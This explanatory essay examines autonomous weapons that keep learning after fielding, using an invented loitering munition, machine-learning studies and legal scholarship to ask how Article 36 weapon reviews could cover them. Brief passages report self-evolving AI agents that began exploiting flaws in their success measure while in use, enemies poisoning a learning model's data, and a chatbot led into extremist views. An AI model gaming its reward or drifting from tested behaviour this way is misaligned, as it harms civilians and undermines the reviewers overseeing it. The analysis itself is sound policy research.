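# Autonomous weapons that keep learning after deployment: unpredictability and legal review

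## What is the worry about weapons that keep learning after they are fielded?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensors and software to select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already own many of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, defines the category broadly. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) includes mines, the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. Apart from mines, most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time.

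Some weapons could keep changing their own behaviour after engineers have tested them, lawyers have reviewed them and troops have received them. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states must check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. The worry is that a weapon that keeps learning will come to behave differently from the version that passed this check, so the approval will no longer describe the weapon in use.

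Autonomy and learning are separate properties. A landmine, for example, is autonomous under the ICRC's definition but does not learn. Boulanin (2015), however, in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, reserved "full autonomy" for systems that can learn and adapt to changing circumstances. Under the ICRC's broader definition, we can ask what learning adds to a weapon that is already autonomous.

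### Frozen models, retraining and learning in use

In machine learning, software adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model fits a set of examples, whereas in conventional programming a person writes the rules by hand. The important questions for a weapon are when the adjusting stops and who can examine the result before the weapon next attacks.

An invented example shows the differences. An army buys 200 loitering munitions for use against armoured vehicles. Each can fly for four hours over an area its operator has chosen. A camera and an infrared sensor feed images to a target recogniser, a model that scores how closely each object on the ground resembles an armoured vehicle. If the score is high enough, the munition dives and destroys itself along with the target. If it finds nothing, it flies home and can go out again.

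A **frozen model** stops learning before the army fields the weapon and stays the same until people replace it. All 200 munitions carry the same recogniser, so a given image gets the same score in every one. The recogniser may still make mistakes, and its makers may be unable to explain them, but it is the same model that the engineers tested.

In **retraining between missions**, people train a new version of the software on fresh data and load it onto weapons already in service. Engineers might collect a month of images from the front, train version 2 and install it on all 200 munitions overnight. The weapon's behaviour changes, possibly a great deal, but only when a new version is installed. This gives people a chance to test each version before it is used, although they may not do so in the middle of a war.

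**Learning in use**, also called online or in situ learning, means that a system changes its own model while operating. When the invented munition's recogniser identifies an armoured vehicle with high confidence, the munition saves the image as a new example and uses it to adjust the recogniser in flight. No person reviews the adjustment before the next attack. After a week of sorties over different ground, the army may have 200 different recognisers, none identical to the one its engineers tested.

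A weapon can also take in new information without learning in this sense. In the ICRC's expert meeting report *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a speaker described C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases. It constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out the zones in which it may fire. On that description, C-RAM can update its firing zones without any change to the program that calculates them.

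The same report defines two terms that people often confuse. Predictability is "knowledge of how the machine will function in a given context", and reliability is "knowledge of how often the machine will function as intended". Suppose that in trials the munition's recogniser classified 97 vehicles in 100 correctly. That figure measures its reliability. Its predictability depends on whether anyone knows that the three errors were all tractors towing trailers, seen from behind at dusk. A commander who had only the figure of 97 would know how often to expect an error, but would not know to keep the munitions away from farmland in the evening. Once the recogniser starts to adjust itself, both kinds of knowledge describe an earlier version of it.

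### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". At each of these stages, a state party must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by "any other rule of international law applicable" to that state.

Article 36 covers the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a weapon, so the duty to review runs from the first concept through prototypes to entry into service. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), the review can be light at the exploratory stage but needs more rigour once development begins, and a weapon that has already passed may need only a streamlined check on adoption. A state that buys a finished weapon abroad must still carry out its own review rather than rely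 on the seller's assurances. The duty also applies to some weapons already in service. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews includes existing weapons that someone has modified in a way that alters their function. How this applies to a weapon that modifies itself is disputed.

Reviewers usually begin by asking whether a treaty or customary law already bans or restricts the weapon, as it does poison and blinding lasers. If no specific rule applies, they turn to the general rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict. These prohibit weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires, and weapons likely to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Under the ICRC's guide, reviewers should consider the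 Martens clause if no rule settles the matter. This old treaty provision appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Buchan rejects this last step, arguing that states in practice treat the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules.

Reviewers need a full technical description of the weapon, the kinds of target it is meant for, and the way troops will use it. They consider only its normal or expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. They can also approve a weapon with conditions on its use. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun which, in tests, tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and base the conditions given to commanders on those results.

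Such test results matter more when a weapon is autonomous. A soldier with a rifle chooses the target, so lawful use depends largely on the soldier. When software recognises the targets, Boulanin points out, lawful use depends mainly on whether the software works as intended where troops deploy it. The review must then consider three further rules of IHL. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and spare civilians. The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) states that reviewers would need a very high level of confidence before approving a weapon that performs targeting functions, and that they cannot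 review it without foreseeing its effects, "notably through testing". An Article 36 review is in this respect a forecast based on tests, and a weapon that keeps learning in use may no longer behave as it did when it was tested.

Few states seem to carry out such reviews. The ICRC wrote on its blog in 2016 that the Protocol had 174 parties, but that only 15 to 20 states were known to conduct their own reviews. Its examples include the United States, which is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The British campaign group Article 36 put the number at fewer than 30 that year. Buchan still relies on a 2019 figure of fewer than 20, and names Israel and the United States as the only states outside the Protocol known to review their weapons.

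These counts cover only known reviewers. The true number may be higher, because states need not publish their reviews and often classify them. Because of this secrecy, and because no international body checks the results, outsiders can say little about how rigorous the reviews are. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2017), compiled national procedures partly to encourage more states to comply. Most countries have no known review for a learning weapon to undermine, so their immediate difficulty may be more basic than anything to do with machine learning.

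### The Versoix meeting

On 15 and 16 March 2016, the ICRC held a meeting in Versoix, Switzerland, on autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. Representatives of twenty states attended, including China, India, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with 14 individual experts in robotics, law, policy and ethics. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The ICRC wrote the summary of the meeting and is solely responsible for it. A remark attributed there to "a speaker" or "one participant" is therefore the ICRC's record of what one unnamed person said, not a finding of the meeting.

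Learning came up most directly in a session on missiles and loitering munitions. The speaker described TARES, a munition for use against equipment, with a range of 200 kilometres, a flight time of four hours and a 20-kilogram warhead. A human still selected its targets, but the speaker thought it was the type of weapon that could become autonomous. Without that human, and with a recogniser that learns, it would be close to the invented munition. The speaker also mentioned research on automatic target recognition, the software that picks out targets from sensor data. The research aimed to add machine learning so that the software could learn new targets in real time and update the target library on board. The speaker stressed that this would be a significant technological challenge, and someone in an earlier session had said it was extremely difficult to develop a machine that adapts its functioning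 to changing circumstances. Both judgements are now a decade old, and the first was about research, not a weapon in service.

Several participants said that weapons capable of machine learning would raise serious questions about predictability. One speaker and one participant went further and said that machine-learning systems were unpredictable by definition. That claim, as the ICRC reports it, is too broad. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that a machine might learn in advance or during operation. A recogniser that stops learning before deployment can be opaque and can fail in surprising ways, but engineers can test it on as many images as they like and expect the next copy to give the same answers. They cannot expect this of a recogniser that will have changed by the time it is used.

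The ICRC's own position, published on 11 April, less than a month after the meeting, was narrower. The ICRC said that weapons able to set their own goals, or to "learn" and adapt their functioning, "would by their nature be unpredictable". It also listed greater mobility and swarms of interacting weapons among the developments that could make weapons less predictable. Ten years later, it still singles out machine learning that can change how a weapon functions after an attack has begun.

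One participant found it hard to see how a system that could teach itself and adapt its functioning would pass an Article 36 legal review, because it would not be predictable. The participant added that any such modification would in principle require a new review, since the system would have become a new weapon.

That remark contains two objections. The first is that reviewers cannot predict what the weapon will do. If they refuse to approve it for that reason, Article 36 has worked, and the state should not field it. The second, that each update creates a new weapon, is more damaging because the review would never end. Suppose each of the 200 munitions updates its recogniser once an hour during a four-hour flight. If every update counts as a new weapon, flying the whole fleet on one day produces 800 new weapons that need review before their next attack, more than any legal office could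 handle. That count includes even the slightest adjustments, though, and Buchan, for one, would require a new review only after a material change.

A speaker in the meeting's opening session had already partly answered the doubt about legal review before anyone raised it. A participant had asked how adaptation and machine learning could be reconciled with predictability. The speaker replied that one had to look at how the adaptation affected compliance with IHL, and that a system might be allowed to learn in some functions while remaining strictly limited in others. Programmers could let the machine do anything not on a list of forbidden actions, or engineers could build the hardware so that it was physically unable to perform them. Separate software or hardware of this sort, which keeps a learning system within a fixed set of allowed behaviours, is called a run-time limit.

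The speaker also saw a problem with the idea, because learning that stays out of target selection can still cause harm. A ground robot might have strict limits on what it could attack but complete freedom in how it got there, and then harm civilians by driving through a village.

The simplest version of this approach would let the munition learn to save fuel in a crosswind but freeze its recogniser, which would remove the feature the army wanted. If the recogniser is to keep learning, the limits have to act from outside it. For example, the warhead could be prevented from arming beyond a boundary on the map, or a fixed second check could block attacks on anything smaller than an armoured vehicle. Reviewers could test both limits before the munition enters service, and neither would change in flight. Inside the boundary, though, the choice between a tank and a combine harvester of the same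 size would still depend on what the recogniser had learned by then.

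## Why does learning after testing make a weapon hard to predict?

Before the army issues the invented munition, its engineers will want to know how often it would attack something it should not. Suppose they run 3,000 trials, each a separate decision on whether to attack, and see no wrongful attacks. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the munition failed on average once in every 1,000 decisions, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the 95% upper bound after n clean trials is roughly 3 divided by n.

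The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent, if they sample the conditions in which troops will use the munition, and if the recogniser in service is the one the engineers tested. A frozen model meets the last condition, so one set of trials covers all 200 munitions. If the recogniser keeps learning in use, the bound no longer holds after the first update. If each munition's recogniser changes once a week and the army wants the same assurance about every new version, the engineers must run 200 × 3,000 = 600,000 trials a week.

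### Frozen models in new surroundings

A weapon can also be unpredictable without learning. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which presents its conclusions from a June 2018 round table with independent experts in robotics and AI, distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Narrow predictability means knowing the process by which a system works, while broad predictability means knowing what will happen when someone switches it on. Some loitering munitions, for example, attack any radar that emits a particular signal. They are highly predictable in the narrow sense, but the user does not know which radar a munition will hit, when it will hit, or whether civilians will be nearby.

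The broad kind of prediction gets harder as the surroundings change. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested a frozen image classifier, one that does not change as it runs, on a standard benchmark of pictures degraded with noise, blur, fog and similar effects. It classified 86.9% of them correctly at the mildest setting and 56.5% at the most severe.

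Engineers have time to study this sort of failure in a frozen recogniser. They can take it to snowy ground, run another 3,000 trials and add the results to what they already know. But the same experiment shows why an army might want a weapon to keep learning in use. When the classifier adjusted itself to the degraded pictures as they arrived, its accuracy at the most severe setting rose from 56.5% to as much as 81.4%. Refusing to let a weapon learn gives up such improvements, and in bad weather the resulting errors might harm civilians.

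### How a learning weapon drifts

A munition that learns in use learns from what it sees where troops send it. After a week over open farmland it has seen many tractors, few buses and perhaps no ambulances, and vehicles often arrive in convoys of similar types. Most learning methods assume the examples are better mixed. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) sorted their test images so that similar objects arrived together. The more they sorted the images, the worse the adapting models did, including those with extra protection against instability.

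Training on narrow data can also erase skills a system already has, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, trained a detector to find drones in thermal images, using three public datasets in turn. In the third, 88% of the drones were tiny and none were large. After the detector trained on the third dataset with no safeguard against forgetting, its score on the first fell from 0.640 to 0.068, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score for large drones fell from 0.494 to zero. It also learned little from the new dataset, where its score peaked at 0.083. Mixing 300 of the old images into the training roughly halved the forgetting, though the researchers tried this only once.

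One objection to the figure of 600,000 trials is that a recogniser that has changed only slightly should behave much as it did before, so the old trials should still count for something. They do if engineers can tell that its behaviour changed only slightly, but they cannot tell this from the size of the change in the model. The drone detector's trained weights (the numbers that learning adjusts) barely moved in the last round. Their cosine similarity to the previous version was 0.987, where 1 means no change in direction. The weights had moved further in the round before, which did little damage.

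Nguyen and colleagues did this training on a supercomputer, so strictly it was retraining, and they could measure the damage it caused before anyone used the retrained system. A munition that adjusted itself in flight would need an onboard test to make the same check.

Errors can also arise because the munition learns from its own labels. In flight nobody tells it whether a label was right, so it learns from its confident mistakes too. Sójka and colleagues tested a common defence, in which the model learns to match a "teacher", a slowly updated average of its own past versions. On a standard stream of corrupted photographs, the model classified 18.0% correctly without adapting and 27.3% when it adapted. When the researchers ran the same stream 20 times over, average accuracy fell to 7.9%, a decline that a test of the usual length would have missed.

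Guha Majumdar and Saha's results are more encouraging. They compared three ways of adapting under 75 combinations of corruption and severity, and each improved accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points on average. None collapsed over a continuous run of 256 batches of images. The length of the run may explain much of the difference between these results and those of Sójka and colleagues. Both groups tested a method called TENT on the same benchmark, where the frozen model scored 56.5% on the most corrupted images. Guha Majumdar and Saha restarted TENT for each kind of corruption and got 81.4%, while Sójka and colleagues ran it without restarting through 20 repeats and got 20.1%. Other differences in settings, including how many images the model saw at once, may also have contributed.

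Even in the encouraging study, each method did worse than the frozen model in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild conditions, such as light fog or a small change in brightness, where the frozen model was already right at least 90% of the time. This matters for a weapon because a reviewer would have been most willing to approve its use in those conditions.

Some systems learn from a score instead of from labels, and a badly chosen score can teach them behaviour their designers did not intend. The ICRC gives the example of a simulated six-legged robot whose designers rewarded it for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. It learned to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. A munition rewarded for every object it destroyed could similarly learn to attack more objects, whether or not they were armoured vehicles. Such a fault may appear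 only after deployment. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that some AI agents that store and reuse their past experience began to exploit flaws in the measure of success while in use, sometimes abruptly. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that such agents became less safe even when the experience they learned from was harmless. Because these are software agents rather than target recognisers, the findings show that the problem can arise but not how often it would in a weapon.

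An enemy may deliberately corrupt the data a weapon learns from. The ICRC expects forces in an armed conflict to try constantly to deceive each other's systems. Deception can also fool a frozen recogniser, but it leaves the model unchanged, whereas deceptive data that enters a learning model's training can affect every later decision. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes such attacks on image classifiers that learn in rounds. By tampering with one round, an attacker can spoil the next and may also make the model forget what it learned in the one before.

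Finally, the 200 munitions will come to behave differently from one another as each learns from different sorties. When one frozen munition attacks a tractor, the army learns something about the other 199. If the munitions have kept learning, the army may learn little about the rest from the same incident. I know of no fleet experiment that measures this, but a radar study comes close.

In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026) trained a classifier on 54 radar waveforms in ten stages, running each learning method six times with the stages in a different order. The average scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for the best method and 4.8 for the least stable one. Even two classifiers with the same average score can make mistakes on different objects.

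### What UNIDIR and the ICRC told diplomats

In 2018, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) wrote *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a primer on AI for the diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to the primer, many advanced machine-learning methods have problems of "predictability, explainability, verifiability, and reliability", and war makes AI systems especially hard to test because adaptation and surprise are common. It also describes how neural networks generally lose an old skill when they learn a new one. This forgetting prevented machines from continually learning new tasks, so it looked like a barrier to building weapons that keep learning. The primer does not discuss Article 36 or explain what these problems mean for legal review.

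In *Unpriming the pump*, Lucy Suchman (2018), an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, objected that the primer opened with rapid advances in AI, illustrated by the game of Go, and left its four problems to the end. She pointed out that supporters of a ban had been raising those problems at the CCW for five meetings. She also rejected the inference from "more intelligent" to "could be granted more autonomy", because success at Go depends on a clear goal and a closed world that a computer can simulate. Her criticism has held up well for learning in use, where AI's limits matter more than its pace of progress.

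Forgetting has since become less of a barrier. In the radar study, which Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped to fund, a classifier with no protection against forgetting ended with a score of 21.2%. The best of 18 protective methods reached 62.8%, not far below the 68.1% that came from retraining on all the data together. That was in the easier version of the task, where the classifier is told which stage a signal belongs to. Without that information, simply replaying old examples closed only about half of the gap between no protection and full retraining. *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (2025) similarly reports that newer methods reduce forgetting, but that performance on old tasks still declines with all of them as new tasks arrive. Because engineers can now measure and reduce forgetting, a weapon that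 learns in use is easier to build, and the worry about it is more practical than it was in 2018.

In reporting on its round table, the ICRC said that most civilian developers stop training a system before they deploy it, because training it while it is in use leads to more errors and failures. It said that systems that continue learning are even less predictable, and gave the example of a chatbot that users quickly led to express extremist views. In the shorter summary it submitted to CCW delegates in August 2019, the ICRC kept its general warning about machine learning but left out the point about learning after deployment.

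### What engineers can do about it

The most cautious option is to freeze the targeting functions and allow learning only elsewhere, such as in flight control. The 3,000 trials then remain valid for the recogniser, but not necessarily for the whole weapon. If the flight software learns to approach lower and faster, the frozen recogniser will have to identify vehicles from angles that were rare in the trials.

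One compromise is to keep a frozen copy of the original model on board as a fixed teacher for the one that learns. When Sójka and colleagues did this, accuracy over the 20 repeats rose from 7.9% to 31.3%. But the fixed teacher lowered the accuracy of some methods that had been doing well, in one case from 52.8% to 35.4%. The model that chooses the targets also still changes, so the original test bound no longer applies.

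Run-time limits, such as a map boundary, can stay as they were when tested, however much the recogniser changes. But engineers can define these limits only by what the weapon can measure, such as position, speed or time since launch, and no sensor directly measures whether a vehicle is civilian.

Even a mathematically proven limit depends on its assumptions. A new obstacle can invalidate a proof that a machine will stay out of regions marked as unsafe. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for repairing the proof around the obstacle after deployment without starting again. Most methods that compute limits during operation guarantee safety only for a bounded time ahead, according to *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025).

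Monitoring means watching for signs that the model or its surroundings have changed. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research, describes systems in which an alarm for such changes triggers a new safety evaluation. That suits a fleet that returns to base between missions better than a munition in the middle of a four-hour flight. The alarm's threshold can also go out of date. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a change in conditions may undermine the data engineers used to set it.

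A harder problem is that the munition has no correct answers to check against, so it cannot count its mistakes. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, found a partial substitute in measuring how far a model's answers had bunched into a few categories. On one difficult benchmark, this measure tracked accuracy with a correlation of 0.88. A monitor like this could catch a recogniser that had begun to label everything a tank, but it would probably miss one that had only started to confuse tanks with combine harvesters.

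Rollback, which restores an earlier version of the model, cannot undo an attack that has already happened, and it is hard to time. Lim and colleagues found that resets at fixed intervals can come too early or too late, and that full resets discard useful learning, so accuracy drops sharply after each one. They got better results by resetting only some of the model's layers, and only when there were signs of trouble.

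Resetting every munition to the original model before each sortie would make testing easier, because engineers could test the learning process as a whole instead of each model it produces. They could simulate 3,000 sorties, let the recogniser learn during each, and count how many end in a wrongful attack. If none did, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.1% per sortie for the entire fleet, without the need for 600,000 trials a week. But the munitions would lose whatever they learned on each sortie. The simulated sorties would also have to resemble real ones, and the ICRC warns that simulations generally cannot replicate the real world even for simple tasks. Replicating it is even harder when an enemy is trying to mislead the munition.

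### Do any weapons in service learn in use?

No weapon in service is publicly known to have targeting functions that learn during use. In its 2019 report the ICRC cited a SIPRI survey that found 49 existing systems fitting its definition of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC wrote that such weapons generally select and attack targets with simple software that follows fixed rules. Its more recent position paper lists the main trends in military investment as AI in targeting, swarms, greater autonomy and a wider range of targets. There the ICRC also warns that weapons whose functioning changes after activation pose a legal problem, but it does not describe them as current practice. Armies keep the details of their software secret, so a weapon that learns during use could be in service without the public knowing.

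Drones in Ukraine seem more likely to be retrained between missions than to learn in use, because developers can then train the model on large computers instead of on the drone. This is an inference from how engineers usually work, not from documents about Ukrainian practice. It is consistent with drone-detection research by Nguyen and colleagues, who needed about a hundred hours of training on machines with four powerful processors each and describe continual learning on a device as an open research problem. Lighter methods such as TENT adjust only a small part of the model, so limited computing power alone may not keep learning out of weapons for long.

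## How could a legal review cover a weapon that changes itself?

In April 2018, SIPRI held an event at the UN in Geneva on legal reviews of autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), the audience's questions centred on the impossibility of reviewing weapons in situ, meaning while troops are using them. The argument that learning makes legal review fail runs as follows:

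1. A state must review a new weapon before using it.
2. To approve the weapon, reviewers must be able to foresee how it will behave in its normal or expected use.
3. If the weapon selects its own targets, reviewers must also foresee whether its attacks will comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, which human attackers used to apply.
4. Nobody can foresee how a weapon will behave after it has learned in use.
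5. Reviewers therefore cannot approve such a weapon, or else their approval will not describe the weapon that troops end up using.

States have a duty to review a weapon before using it. The American weapons lawyer W. Hays Parks called Article 36 "prospective" in 2005, and a review that came only after an unlawful attack would defeat the article's purpose. But Article 36 does not require a single review to cover the weapon's whole life.

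Reviewers need to foresee only behaviour that could break the law. If the invented munition learns to use less fuel, they need to know only whether this affects what it attacks or how. At the Geneva event, Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said that perfect predictability is impossible for autonomous weapons, but that states should still test them extensively and train their operators.

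It is less clear how well a machine must comply with the targeting rules. For human attackers, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used the standard of "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, and at least two states use "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement. Neither phrase translates into a failure rate. Some weapons lawyers would require a machine to do at least as well as a trained human operator, while others would set the threshold according to the possible consequences of a failure. Suppose tests show that fewer than one sortie in 1,000 ends in a wrongful attack. If all 200 munitions fly every day, the army could still make a wrongful attack about every five days, and Article 36 does not specify whether that rate is acceptable.

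Nobody can foresee what some weapons will learn, but others are more predictable. To approve a weapon in a single review, reviewers would have to work out everything it might encounter, how each encounter might change it, and whether it would still behave lawfully after any combination of changes. That is probably impossible for a munition that learns freely for years against an enemy who is trying to deceive it, but it may be feasible for one that can learn very little or only for a short time. A single, permanent approval therefore cannot be justified for a weapon that learns without restriction, though it remains an open question whether further reviews could keep up with its changes.

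### When a changed weapon counts as new

Lawyers usually justify further reviews by treating a modified weapon as a new one. The ICRC's 2006 guide covers modifications that alter a weapon's function, and also any weapon that has passed a review "but that is subsequently modified". This wording may have been meant for changes that people make, but it does not exclude changes that a weapon makes to itself.

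Read literally, the phrase about subsequent modification covers every update, however slight, and would lead to the 800 reviews a day in the earlier example. Most lawyers set a higher threshold. Buchan requires a new review only after a material change. For example, software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if someone modifies it to pursue attackers into their networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not.

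The *Tallinn Manual*, in which legal experts restate how international law applies to cyber operations, similarly distinguishes "significant changes" from "minor changes" that leave a weapon's operational effects as they were. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), recommend the same standard for AI systems, though they acknowledge that the boundary is hard to define in practice. The ICRC now looks at which functions have changed, and requires a new review if machine learning alters a weapon's functioning in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets. This would cover changes to the munition's recogniser, but not necessarily to its flight control.

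All these thresholds are harder to apply when a weapon changes itself. Engineers who modify a weapon know that they have done so, and usually why, but nobody intends any particular change to the munition's recogniser. As with the drone detector, the size of a change is also a poor predictor of its effect.

Someone has to test the changed weapon to find out whether the change was material. Buchan rejects the view that AI weapons need continuous review. His threshold of material change would spare lawyers a great deal of work, but engineers would still have to monitor the munition continuously to know when a new review was needed. In 2017, Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen described a weapon that would report what it had learned so that its users could judge whether it needed another review, but a munition that cannot detect its own errors would do this poorly.

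### Repeated review and its condition

The main answer is to keep reviewing the weapon after it enters service. Vestner and Rossi (2021), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, describe growing support for this approach. Reviewers would first certify the weapon for a limited set of scenarios, accepting that their tests were incomplete. Developers would then monitor it in use and report to regulators, who could re-evaluate it and order corrections. Vestner and Rossi also argue that engineers must translate the law into technical specifications that the system can follow, so that the technical and legal assessments become one.

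Monitors may detect a violation only after an attack. If lawyers review the munitions every Friday, one of them could learn on Monday to mistake combine harvesters for tanks and attack a harvester on Tuesday. The army would then have used a weapon whose new behaviour nobody had reviewed.

To meet this objection, legal scholars who accept repeated review have proposed that each review, including the one before the weapon enters service, must cover the weapon's present behaviour and any behaviour it might reasonably be able to adopt before the next review. Reviewers must also be sufficiently certain that the weapon will not behave in any other way before then. If the reviewers are right, they will have considered every behaviour before the weapon displays it, and the reviews together will satisfy Article 36.

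The condition still requires reviewers to forecast the munition's behaviour, but over a shorter period. The more the learning algorithm can change the munition in a day, the sooner lawyers must review it again, or the more behaviour they must approve in advance. Reviewers meeting on a Friday could not allow another week of learning just because the munition was behaving well that day. They would need evidence about what it could become by the following Friday, which in practice means that engineers must limit how far it can change.

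Resetting every munition to its original recogniser before each sortie nearly meets the condition. Each munition can then learn for at most four hours, so reviewers need to look only one sortie ahead, and one review based on simulated sorties can cover all 200.

The ICRC interprets the law to mean that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, and that the user must ensure at that moment that every strike it might make would be lawful. On this reading, a munition that learns in flight changes during the attack, when no lawyer can examine it.

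### Limits on what a weapon may learn

The same scholars suggest that some learning needs no new review. They distinguish optimising, in which a weapon finds better ways to pursue a fixed goal, from modifying, in which it changes more than its efficiency. A weapon built to locate and shoot targets would be optimising if it learned to aim slightly ahead of a moving one.

A weapon can keep the same goal and still become unlawful. The munition that attacks a combine harvester still has the goal of destroying armoured vehicles. The scholars therefore add that learning counts as optimising only if it does not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. Under this rule, the weapon that shoots moving targets could not learn to attack closer to civilians than its original review considered, even if doing so would destroy more targets. If learning creates a new kind of risk to civilians, or increases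 an existing one, the weapon needs another legal review.

The result of this test depends on how reviewers measure risk. The adapting classifiers that Guha Majumdar and Saha tested improved on average but did worse than the frozen model in a few conditions, most of them mild. If the munition improved overall but made more mistakes in light fog, its learning would look like optimising on average but like modifying in fog. Reviewers would have to check each condition separately, because an improvement in snow doesn't protect civilians who live where fog is common.

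In 2018, William Boothby, a British weapons lawyer, considered whether learning made a weapon more or less restrictive. He accepted a weapon learning to detect civilians and other protected people or objects more reliably, but not loosening preset constraints that reflect targeting law. For anything in between, he wanted testers to determine how the weapon's learning is limited and whether every possible outcome would comply with the law.

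Engineers could build a version of Boothby's rule into the munition by keeping the frozen recogniser and adding a learning one that can only call off attacks. The munition would then attack only objects that both recognisers accepted, so learning could never add a target that the tested model would have rejected. But if the frozen recogniser missed tanks in snow, the munition would keep missing them. Wrongful attacks could also increase, because a munition that wrongly called off an attack on a tank might fly on and hit a tractor that both recognisers misclassified as a tank.

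### Reviewing 200 munitions during a war

If the munitions keep what they learn from one sortie to the next, reviewers need regular access to them. Engineers would need time, equipment and expertise near the front to test weapons that the army wants to launch again. The munitions they tested would also be unrepresentative, because only those that found nothing to attack return. Reviewers could never examine a recognition model that had chosen a target unless the munition transmitted it before diving.

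Testing a sample would save some work. Suppose the engineers pick 51 of the 200 munitions at random and find that none has drifted. If their tests are reliable, they can be 95% confident that fewer than ten of the 200 have drifted. At 3,000 trials each, this takes 153,000 trials, and it may still leave as many as nine munitions that have drifted in service. The result also starts to go out of date once the munitions fly again.

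The army could instead carry out the review at the front. Article 36 does not require a standing committee, and Buchan accepts that a commander can carry out a review, probably with a legal adviser, but he doubts they would have the technical knowledge to review complex AI. Germany already reviews cyber tools while planning operations, and Vestner and Borgesano think this model could be useful for AI systems. But armed forces generally tailor a cyber tool to one operation or target, so a lawyer can examine the version they are about to use. A lawyer at the munitions' airfield would have to review 200 versions, all of which would change again after take-off.

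### Whether reviewers must understand the weapon

Even if a reviewer had perfect access, lawyers would disagree about what the reviewer needs to know. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, takes the view most favourable to learning weapons. Hua starts from the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, rather than from Article 36, and adopts legal scholar Alan Schuller's test of whether the weapon's compliance with IHL is reasonably predictable. Under this test, if compliance is reasonably predictable, no person needs to approve each attack or be able to override it, even if nobody can explain the weapon's decisions. Hua adds that designers must make compliance as predictable as feasible, since they can program a weapon to prefer the option most likely to be lawful.

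Hua thinks human control could matter most during design, testing and verification. Tests should include different operators, because some people trust a machine too much and others override it when it is right. This advice is useful for any autonomous weapon, but Hua's optimism about learning weapons rests heavily on AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go by playing against itself and surpassed human players. Suchman's objection to drawing conclusions about war from Go applies here too. AlphaGo Zero also learned only in training, before its makers measured its strength, so its success isn't evidence that a system should keep learning while in use.

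Buchan is less willing to rely on results alone. He warns that if a weapon distinguishes combatants from civilians in tests but nobody can explain how, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". He expects technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts cannot, reviewers may have to restrict the system to defensive tasks or stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If these measures are impossible or inadequate, reviewers may reject the system.

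The ICRC takes the strictest position. It says that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is like "blind firing". If machine learning can change a weapon during an attack, so that it uses force in ways its user did not foresee, the ICRC considers it likely to be indiscriminate by nature. Existing law prohibits such weapons, so a reviewer who agreed with the ICRC would have to reject the weapon, and the question of repeated review would not arise.

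This reading doesn't seem to hold for every learning weapon. If the munition resets before each sortie and can attack only inside a boundary drawn around a tank column in empty desert, its users might well be able to direct it at a military objective and limit its effects, even though its recogniser changes in flight.

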